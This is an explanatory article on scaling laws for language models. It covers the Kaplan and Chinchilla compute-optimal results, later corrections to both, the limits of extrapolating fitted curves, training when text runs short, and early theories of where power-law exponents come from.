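# Scaling laws for language models and whether deep-learning breakthroughs will keep arriving

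## What a scaling law is and what would count as a breakthrough

A neural scaling law is a measured relationship between the size of a neural network's training run and the performance of the finished network. The relationship is unusually regular in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their prediction error falls along a smooth curve as engineers add parameters, text and computing power. Developers rely on these curves to make expensive decisions. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), describes how developers fit a formula to small training runs and extrapolate from it to design large ones.

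The first question is how far to trust the regularities, since researchers found them by experiment and still argue about why they hold. The second is whether researchers will keep making discoveries as important as those that accompanied the growth in scale, such as the transformer (the network design used in nearly all current language models) and reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Stating either question precisely requires some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

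### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text in tokens, which are often whole short words and sometimes fragments of longer ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text in which a token averaged 4.3 characters, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model is a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the text so far. It estimates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

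Pretraining sets most of those numbers. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the process. Developers start with random parameters and have the model assign probabilities to each token in a passage from a large corpus, given only the tokens before it. They score these predictions against the real text, then adjust the parameters to make the real text more probable. They repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens and call the result a base model.

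The score is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate", and the probabilities used here are invented. Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.40 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.05 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 2.996, 0.916 and 2.996, and the loss is their average, 2.303. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity, which here is 10. This means that over these three tokens the model was about as uncertain as if ten continuations had been equally likely each time. A better model that gave "chocolate" 0.10 instead would have a loss of 2.07 and a perplexity of 7.9. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8 and a perplexity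 of 50,257.

When the loss is computed with base-2 logarithms, it is also the average number of bits per token needed to store the text without error, using the model's predictions to encode it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) therefore treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to adopt perplexity as a common measure.

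A loss figure means little by itself, though. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so splitting the same text into longer tokens raises the loss per token even if the model is no worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that scores vary with the tokenizer and dataset, which differ between model families. It is safest to compare models on the same held-out text (text that none of them saw in training), split into tokens in the same way.

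Loss also covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. Pretraining produces a base model that continues text, which alone does not make it a good assistant or a careful problem solver. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever produced a rewarded attempt, such as a maths answer that was checked and found correct. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies the knowledge and the later stages let the model draw on it. Mowshowitz thinks a measure confined to pretraining misses at least half of what matters.

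### Parameters, data and compute

Three quantities describe the size of a pretraining run: the number of parameters, N; the number of training tokens, D; and the training compute, C, which counts individual additions and multiplications, or floating-point operations (FLOP). A simple approximation links them:

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues get the 6 by counting operations per parameter. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or four. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token.

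For example, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained a model called Chinchilla for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so C is 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations every second would need almost 19 years for that. An older model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, so the two runs used nearly the same amount of compute although Gopher was four times the size of Chinchilla. For any fixed amount of compute, some combination of N and D gives the lowest loss, and researchers call that combination compute-optimal. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains how a run can miss it in either direction. With too few parameters, the model cannot represent what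 it could otherwise learn from the data, and with too little data, the extra parameters stay undertrained.

The approximation leaves out part of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which becomes significant when a model processes very long texts. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N must count only the active parameters.

### Power laws and the floor beneath them

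In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For loss and compute the simplest version is

L(C) = (K/C)^α

where K is a constant and α is the exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = α log K − α log C, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. On a graph whose axes both step up by factors of ten, a power law is therefore straight, and researchers look for that line when they plot their results.

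Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. At that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, and a hundred times the compute multiplies it by 0.79. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a millionfold increase. With an exponent of 0.10, it would still take roughly a thousandfold increase.

No line of this kind can run down to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Plenty of words can truthfully follow "I really like", and a perfect model would still be unsure which one the writer chose. Most later work therefore adds a floor. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, write the law for compute-optimal training as

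L(C) = E + A(C/C₀)^−γ

Here E is the irreducible loss, C₀ is a reference budget, A is the reducible loss at that budget, and γ is the exponent. Only the part of the loss above E follows a straight line on logarithmic axes. Hoffmann and colleagues split this reducible part into two terms: L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the finite amount of training. Each term shrinks at its own rate.

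Whether a fit includes a floor greatly affects its predictions. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.70. One researcher fits a pure power law with exponent 0.05, and another fits a floor of 1.70 plus a power law with exponent 0.15.

| Increase in compute | Loss, pure power law | Loss, power law with floor |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 10 times | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| 100 times | 2.14 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 times | 1.91 | 2.05 |
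| 1,000,000 times | 1.35 | 1.83 |

No realistic experiment could tell these curves apart over the first factor of ten. Over a factor of a million, their predictions of how much the model has left to gain range from a great deal to almost nothing. Exponents from different formulas are also not comparable, since 0.05 and 0.15 describe the same early data here. The floor is hard to measure because nobody has trained a model that reaches it. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that it is about 1.7 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms).

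### A fitted curve

"Law" is a strong word for these formulas, which are curves fitted to measurements. Engineers fit similar curves for metal fatigue by testing samples under several loads and plotting how many cycles each one survives, and they treat the curves with care outside the range of the tests. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no "solid theoretical understanding for any of our proposed scaling laws" and that, without one, it was hard to say when to trust the laws. They compared them to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas while ignoring its individual molecules. Physicists eventually derived that law from the motion of molecules, and Kaplan and colleagues hoped for a similar derivation of their scaling laws.

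The numbers in a scaling law depend partly on who fits it. Li and colleagues trace disagreements between studies, including one over the best ratio of tokens to parameters, to differences in the equation, the training set-up and the method of fitting. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a scaling law "a local empirical model". The word "local" matters because the slope can change from one regime to another.

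Theory has begun to explain some scaling exponents. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context lengthens, and how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with the distance between them. The prediction has no adjustable constants, and it matched the learning curves of models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. It covers only this one exponent, in the case where data is the bottleneck. Some researchers doubt that exponents come from the data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the exponents are universal and that research should focus on explaining the coefficients of the power laws.

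### What a discovery can do to the curve

A scaling law describes one way of training, so a better way of training has its own curve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by their compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs a third of the compute to match the old one, its gain is three. It is useful to know whether and how this gain changes as training runs grow.

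Sometimes a new method shifts the whole curve without changing its slope, so it reduces the compute needed by the same factor on a small run as on an enormous one. One example is Muon, a recent optimizer. An optimizer is the rule that turns prediction errors into adjustments of the parameters. Chen and colleagues cite work in which Muon improved compute efficiency by 40 per cent over AdamW, a standard optimizer, at every scale tested. This is the common kind of gain. Seven gains of that size would improve efficiency by a factor of about ten if they multiplied cleanly.

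A discovery can also change the exponent, in which case the factor by which it reduces compute grows with the size of the run. Suppose two methods perform equally well at some small amount of compute and, ignoring the floor, the old one has an exponent of 0.050 and the new one 0.055. At ten times that compute, the new method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2, which is easy to miss. The factor is 2.8 at a hundred thousand times the original compute and 8 at ten billion times.

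The transformer is the best-supported case. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. None of these models had more than 29 million parameters, so any estimate of the gap at modern scale is an extrapolation.

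Many researchers have assumed that architectural changes rarely alter the scaling exponent. Chen and colleagues dispute this with a method that adds layers to a model partway through training. Its advantage over a standard transformer was 1.55-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8-fold at 1.2 × 10²¹, and they project 2.7-fold at 10²⁵. The measured rise is encouraging, but the projection extends almost four orders of magnitude beyond their largest run, and they note that techniques that help small models can lose their advantage in large ones.

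Savings can grow with scale even when the exponent stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of switching from the budget split recommended by Kaplan's team to the one recommended by Hoffmann's. The two splits perform about equally well on small runs, but the gap between them widens as runs get larger. The term "scale-dependent improvement" covers both this case and a true change of exponent.

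The remaining possibility is a new quantity to scale. For years, scaling a language model mostly meant raising N and D. With reasoning models, developers can also increase the compute they use for reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while it works on an answer, known as test-time compute. Neither appears in the formulas above. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the top score on this index began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning were on the rise. The timing suggests that they contributed to the speedup but doesn't establish it.

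Here, a breakthrough means a discovery that shifts a scaling curve by a large factor, changes its exponent, or introduces a new quantity to scale. "Large" has no sharp boundary, but Muon's 40 per cent is too small and a tenfold saving would be enough. Fame and cleverness are not part of the definition. A breakthrough can look trivial at first, because a better exponent may show almost no benefit in the small experiments where researchers try out new ideas.

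A record of progress over time cannot separate these cases. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation group METR, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But the graph plots loss against date, so bigger training budgets, a shifted curve or a steeper one could each have caused the faster fall. Raschka has asked for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. To tell the causes apart, researchers need to train many models and change one thing at a time.

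## Controlled training runs: how the scaling laws were found and corrected

Researchers ran experiments of this kind long before today's chatbots existed. In 1993 Corinna Cortes and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories wanted to avoid training poor classifiers on a whole dataset, which was slow and expensive on the computers of the time. In *Learning Curves* they trained each classifier on small samples, fitted power laws to its errors, and used the fits to predict its error after training on the full set. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained programs to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", on growing portions of a billion-word corpus. The programs kept getting more accurate up to the full billion words.

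Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu brought the method to deep learning in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained leading networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on subsets of their data, roughly doubling the subset each time. For each subset, they searched for the model size that did best on held-out examples. This took about 50 years of GPU time. In every domain the error fell along a power law, but the exponents differed widely.

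| Task | Exponent | Growth in data needed to halve the error, ignoring any floor |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 39,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| German-to-English translation | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Image classification | 0.309 | 9 times |

Existing theory mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, so language models improved much more slowly with data than theory suggested. Changing the network design did not help, since two quite different designs for predicting words had almost exactly the same exponent. For predicting characters, a better optimizer lowered the whole curve by about 5 per cent but did not change its slope.

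The power law also failed on very small datasets. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the image models did no better than guessing. When the largest language models had higher error than the power law predicted, Hestness and colleagues took that as a sign of bad settings, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. This is sensible engineering, and later researchers worked the same way. But it means that a scaling law partly reflects how well researchers tuned the runs, so a bend in the curve could come from a real limit or from a poor learning rate.

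Researchers still needed a formula that combined data and model size. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) trained networks on six image datasets and three text datasets, with 42 to 49 combinations of model size and data size for each. For networks that did clearly better than guessing, their formula for the error was a constant plus one power law in data and another in parameters, the same form that Hoffmann's team later made famous. Fitting the formula only to runs with up to a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, they predicted the error at full size to within about 5 per cent on both ImageNet, a standard image collection, and a set of Wikipedia articles.

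### Kaplan's laws and the case for bigger models

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, studied the transformer on a much larger scale. Their text, about 23 billion tokens, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on amounts of text ranging from 22 million tokens to the full set.

Some details of the set-up matter for what happened later. A model adjusts its parameters once per step, after processing a batch of tokens, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Most of the runs used batches of about 524,000 tokens. The learning rate rose during the first 3,000 steps, called warm-up, and then declined slowly towards zero over 250,000 steps. Kaplan and colleagues left the parameters of the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, out of N because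 the trends looked cleaner without them.

The model's shape turned out to matter little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Parameters, data and compute mattered a lot, and the loss followed a power law in each of them as long as the other two were plentiful:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050

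The first law, for parameters, comes from models trained until further training barely helped. The second, for data, comes from training one large model on subsets of the text and stopping each run when the held-out loss stopped falling. The third, for compute, gives the lowest loss that a model of any size reaches with a given amount of compute, after a correction for inefficient batch sizes. By these laws, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5 per cent and doubling the data lowers it by 6 per cent. The trend in parameters held over six orders of magnitude and the trend in compute over eight.

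Kaplan and colleagues found that, as the compute budget C grew, the best model size grew as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for the data. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger and train it on less than twice as many tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Large models learned more from each token, so the most efficient use of compute was to train a big one and stop early, at a loss about 10 per cent above the level it would eventually reach.

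Later in 2020, Tom Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues reported similar laws for images, video, mathematics problems and combinations of images and text in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. The best model size again grew as compute raised to a power of roughly 0.7. Developers followed the advice to put most additional compute into larger models. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia then trained a model three times as large, with 530 billion parameters, on 270 billion tokens.

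Kaplan and colleagues had noticed a problem with their own equations. If data grows with compute C only as about C^0.26, the data law allows the loss to fall only as about C^−0.03, yet the compute law has it falling as C^−0.05. The two curves must eventually cross, after which the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data could support. They put the crossing at around 10²⁴ FLOP and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. A more mundane explanation is that they had underestimated how fast data should grow. If data grows as C^0.5, the data law allows the loss to fall as C^−0.048, and the contradiction nearly disappears.

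### Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They used three methods to estimate the best split between parameters and data.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used complete training curves as one way to estimate the best model size for a given amount of compute. The paper trained each model size four times, over planned lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16, and then found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best model size grew as C^0.50, where C is training compute.

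In another method, the team set nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. They trained models of different sizes at each budget, giving the larger ones fewer tokens so that every run used the same compute. The final losses at each budget formed a valley when plotted against model size, and the team fitted a parabola to find its lowest point. The exponent this time was 0.49.

They also fitted a formula to all the final losses:

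L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Replacing D with C/(6N) in the formula gives the loss as a function of N, and the best N is where the slope is zero. At that point, the benefit of a slightly larger model exactly cancels the harm from training it on less data, so 0.34 times the parameter term equals 0.28 times the data term. The best model size then grows as C^0.46. All three estimates were far from Kaplan's 0.73, and they all implied that with ten times the compute, the model should be about three times larger and trained on about three times as much text.

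A direct test at 10²¹ FLOP supported this. Kaplan's formula called for a model of 4.7 billion parameters and Hoffmann's training-curve method for one of 2.9 billion. The team trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The expensive test was Chinchilla against Gopher, on nearly equal compute. The formula gives these losses:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from finite size | Loss from finite data | Total, with the floor of 1.69 |
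|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Kaplan's split of Chinchilla's budget | about 490 billion | about 200 billion | 0.043 | 0.282 | 2.01 |

Gopher had more parameters than it needed and far too little training data. Shrinking the model to a quarter of its size raises the loss by 0.03, and the extra tokens lower it by almost 0.09. Training cannot remove most of Gopher's loss of 1.99, so the net reduction of 0.06 is nearly a fifth of the part it can remove.

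The finished models supported this. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every section of the Pile, a large and varied text collection, though Hoffmann and colleagues warned that a model trained on more text might have seen more of the test material. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly against Gopher's 60.0. It also needed much less computing power to run. The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of text, and because there were only two runs to compare at that scale.

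### Why Kaplan's exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan's exponent to the learning rate schedule, a plausible explanation that turned out to be mostly wrong. Kaplan's schedule suited runs of 130 billion tokens, so a run judged after far fewer had not yet benefited from a declining learning rate and looked worse than it should have. Two teams worked out the real causes of the exponent in 2024.

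*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) starts with Kaplan's omission of the embedding table from the parameter count, N. The omission matters little for a large model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, which has about 1.5 billion parameters outside the table and 80 million inside it. But one of Kaplan's small models, with 2 layers and a width of 128, had about 0.4 million parameters outside the table and 6.4 million inside it, so N left out over 90 per cent of the model. The table's share shrinks as models grow, so Kaplan's count grows faster than the true total, which makes the exponent too high.

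To see whether this was enough to explain the gap, Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to generate artificial training curves for models of Kaplan's sizes. They then analysed the curves as Kaplan had, without counting the embedding table. The best model size appeared to grow with an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, although the exponent in the formula was near 0.5. When they checked this on five real models, all with under 5 million parameters, the exponent was 0.49 with the table counted and 0.74 without it.

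The same exercise helped explain a second disagreement, over how fast loss falls with compute. Kaplan found an exponent of 0.057 before correcting for batch size, while Hoffmann's results gave 0.155 to 0.178 for reducible loss. When Pearce and Song fitted a power law with no floor to their simulated small models, they got 0.066 to 0.069. Much of the gap between the two teams' exponents therefore came from the formula they chose and the size of their models.

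In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) recreated Kaplan's set-up and corrected it one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text. They started from Kaplan's exponent of 0.88, the value before the batch-size correction.

| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
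| Kaplan's, reproduced | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the model's final layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decline to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and optimizer settings by model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The final layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token. Like the embedding table, it takes up a large share of a small model, and Kaplan's estimate of compute left it out. The warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the best total training length for some small models, so those models needed extra tokens to get past it. The batches were also so large that small models trained for the best length took only a few hundred steps. These faults either made small models seem to need more data than they did or understated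 the compute they used. Both effects made the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

Hoffmann's explanation accounts for a small part of the drop, the step from 0.60 to 0.57. The runs in the last row of the table had no learning-rate decline, and their result still matches Hoffmann's. A declining learning rate lowers the loss for every model but leaves the best model size about the same.

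Each of these faults matters less as models grow, so the mistakes would have done little harm if Kaplan's team had trained only large models. Instead, the team measured a real pattern in small models and extended it to compute budgets where its causes no longer applied, and for two years developers built models that were too big.

### Refitting the formula

Hoffmann's analysis also had a flaw. Under the published formula, 0.34 times the parameter term should equal 0.28 times the data term for a compute-optimal model, but at Chinchilla's size the two products are 0.028 and 0.046. The formula therefore implied that Chinchilla should have been even smaller and trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, rather than the 20 DeepMind used.

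Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed the mismatch. They did not have the original data, so they extracted it from a chart in the paper, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the colour. They recovered 245 runs, set aside five odd ones and fitted the formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The refit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods and with Chinchilla itself. Hoffmann's team had made two mistakes. They reported the data exponent as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849, and that rounding alone inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which the team confirmed. The early stop explained why the error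 range on the model-size exponent was so narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455. A range that narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and the team had fewer than 500.

Nobody had used the faulty numbers to build Chinchilla, so the advice survived. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, a 2025 follow-up, perturbed the inputs to Hoffmann's analysis and found that its guidance held. One reason is that a model can be somewhat larger or smaller than the best size without needing much more compute. By Kaplan's estimate, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 per cent more. Many developers now deliberately train models smaller than the optimum for longer, because smaller models cost less to run.

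Other conclusions depend on which formula is used, even though both describe the same experiments. By the printed formula, training could still lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.25 before it reached the floor, but by the refit, only by 0.16. The printed formula also implies that an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a slightly higher loss than Chinchilla, at 1.941 against 1.937, which would favor data over size. With the refitted constants, the infinite model would have the lower loss, at 1.95 against 1.97.

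### Predicting GPT-4

Most tests of scaling laws are backtests, in which researchers hide some results and predict them from the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a real forecast. The company trained a series of small models by the same method as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using any partial results from it, the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data.

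OpenAI's forecast is the best public evidence that a scaling law can predict results for models much larger than those used to fit it. It required keeping the method the same from the smallest model to the largest and predicting a single number, the loss on one fixed set of text. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because OpenAI published neither the model's size nor its compute. They also cannot tell how many similar forecasts at other companies were wrong.

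Porian and colleagues extrapolated about as far on a university budget. Their tuned runs all used less than 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, yet the line fitted to them came within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's actual size at more than 20,000 times the compute, though they knew that size in advance. They also found that loss extrapolated well only in the tuned experiments, and suggested using this as a test. If the loss of larger runs cannot be predicted from small ones, the settings are probably wrong.

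### When the text runs out

All these laws assume a steady supply of fresh text. Hoffmann's results made that assumption less safe, because a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need an estimated 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion. A developer who runs short has to repeat text, and neither Kaplan's compute law nor Hoffmann's formula distinguishes a new token from a repeated one.

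Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the difference in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), training models of up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, many of them repeats. They kept Hoffmann's formula and replaced D with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. The first few repeats are nearly as good as new text. Four passes over a corpus are worth as much as one pass over about 3.7 times as much new text, and 16 passes are worth 10.6 times as much. This multiple never exceeds 16.4, however long training continues. Extra parameters lost their value faster than extra passes did, so a developer short of text should put more of any additional compute into extra passes than into a larger model.

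A better training method can change Muennighoff's constant of 16.4, so it shouldn't be read as a fixed limit on what a model can learn from a body of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Konwoo Kim and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go if they had only 200 million tokens but unlimited compute. With standard settings, more passes and more parameters eventually made the models worse, because they began to memorise the text. Making the penalty on large parameters about 30 times stronger than usual fixed this, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. The researchers estimated that the two methods together could match the standard recipe with about a fifth of the data. That estimate is the end point of a fitted curve, and the dataset was tiny by industrial standards, so the full saving may not carry over to larger corpora.

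### How far to trust a fit

A formula that fits its data closely may still predict poorly beyond it. *Skaling* (2026) compares several formulas on existing collections of training runs. On one collection, Hoffmann's formula accounts for 99.5 per cent of the variation in loss, but its error is about three times as large on runs far outside the fitted range as on runs inside it. On another collection, it is more than six times as large. Fitting the formula to a sparser, L-shaped selection of runs from the first collection quadrupled the error far outside the range. A new formula that combines features of Hoffmann's and Kaplan's roughly halved the error inside the range, but it was hardly better than Hoffmann's far outside it when fitted to the full first collection.

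Rival formulas can also give similar predictions within the range of the training runs but different ones beyond it, as the curves with and without a floor did. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls this the Rashomon effect. Even the fixed-budget method relies on an assumption, because it fits a symmetric parabola to a valley that is symmetric only if α and β are equal. The lowest point of the fitted parabola therefore depends somewhat on which model sizes the researchers chose to train. Czech and colleagues examined the resulting bias in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026).

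The lines may not be quite straight either. Hoffmann and colleagues got different slopes when they fitted the small, middle and large thirds of their results separately, and the largest runs suggested that models should be even smaller. Their recommendations did not account for this curvature. The best model size also depends on data quality. The Chinese company DeepSeek found that cleaner text favoured larger models trained on fewer tokens.

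Developers can use a set of controlled runs to predict results between the sizes they measured and for a run somewhat larger than any of them. They can predict still larger runs if they keep the method fixed and have tuned it at every size, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. They cannot locate the loss floor this way, because that requires extrapolating to infinite model size and data. Two fits to the same runs gave floors of 1.69 and 1.82.

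Controlled training runs also reveal little about methods that nobody included in them. Hestness and colleagues tried several kinds of network in 2017 and reported that they had "yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent", but all their language models were LSTMs or other recurrent networks. Researchers at Google had published the transformer six months earlier, and Gundlach's team later found that its advantage over LSTMs grows with scale.

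## Theory: why loss might follow a power law

Researchers need to know where the exponent comes from to judge whether an untried design would have a steeper curve. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still treats the exponent's origin as an open question. Its possible sources include the data, the network's design and the optimizer.

Deriving a power law is easy, because most theories of why loss follows one contain a quantity that the theorist can set freely. Such a theory predicts the exponent only if researchers can measure that quantity without first looking at the loss curve, since otherwise they can choose its value to match whatever exponent they find.

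### Dividing up a surface

The oldest explanation of the exponent in deep learning is geometric. A photograph of a face has millions of pixels, but far fewer numbers can describe most of the ways faces differ. Photographs of faces therefore lie close to a low-dimensional surface, called a manifold, inside the space of possible images. The number of independent directions along the surface is its intrinsic dimension, d. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a network finds this surface and uses its parameters to divide it into ever smaller regions.

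Take a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and cut it into small cubes of side s. There are s^−d of them, so a network with about one parameter per small cube has s = N^(−1/d). If the network draws a straight-line approximation to a smooth function inside each cube, its error there is proportional to s². The loss grows with the square of the error, so it is proportional to s⁴, and

L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

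Halving the side of the cubes takes 2^d times as many parameters. When d is large, improvement is slow and can continue over many orders of magnitude.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this by measuring d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in a network's last hidden layer. In artificial tasks, a random "teacher" network with 2 to 19 inputs labelled the data and "student" networks learned to copy it. The exponents followed 4/d closely. Language did not fit nearly as well. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 corresponds to a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension was at least 90. Sharma and Kaplan point out that 4/d is a lower bound on the exponent, since a network can learn a function with simple structure faster. The exponent for language satisfies this bound, but so would any exponent above about 0.044. Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34, from a formula with a floor, corresponds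 to a dimension of about 12, which is even further from the measurement.

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) distinguished two regimes. In the variance-limited regime, a small network of fixed size is trained on more and more data, and its loss approaches its limit in proportion to 1/D, much as the average of a random sample stabilizes as the sample grows. Widening a network on a small fixed dataset has a similar effect. The exponent of 1 held for every combination of network and dataset they tried. Large models usually train in the resolution-limited regime, where the quantity that developers increase is also the bottleneck. In this regime, the exponent depends on the manifold. The 4/d rule again worked for student networks trained to copy teacher networks, but Bahri and colleagues called the relationship "less clear" on real images.

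One of their experiments does support the general idea. Merging the 100 classes of an image collection into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images of a similar collection strongly affected it. The exponent seems to depend more on the inputs than on the labels. This idea is harder to apply to text, because tokens are discrete and have no obvious manifold.

### Learning common things first

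Text follows a well-known power law called Zipf's law: a word's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank in the frequency list. In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), Marcus Hutter showed how such a distribution can produce a scaling law.

Suppose each example contains one feature, and the learner answers correctly only if it has seen that feature before. Let the k-th most common feature have a probability proportional to k^−(1+a). After P examples, the learner has probably seen every feature whose probability is above 1/P, which means those up to a rank of about

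K = P^(1/(1+a))

The error is the combined probability of all the rarer features, which is proportional to K^−a. Substituting for K gives

error ∝ P^(−a/(1+a))

Halving the error takes four times as much data when a = 1 (an exponent of 0.5) and 2,048 times as much when a = 0.1 (an exponent of about 0.09).

Hutter's learner has unlimited memory, so his model doesn't predict how loss depends on the number of parameters, N. In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that networks learn discrete skills, called quanta, whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. If a network has room for the K most common skills, and K is proportional to N, its remaining loss is proportional to N^−a.

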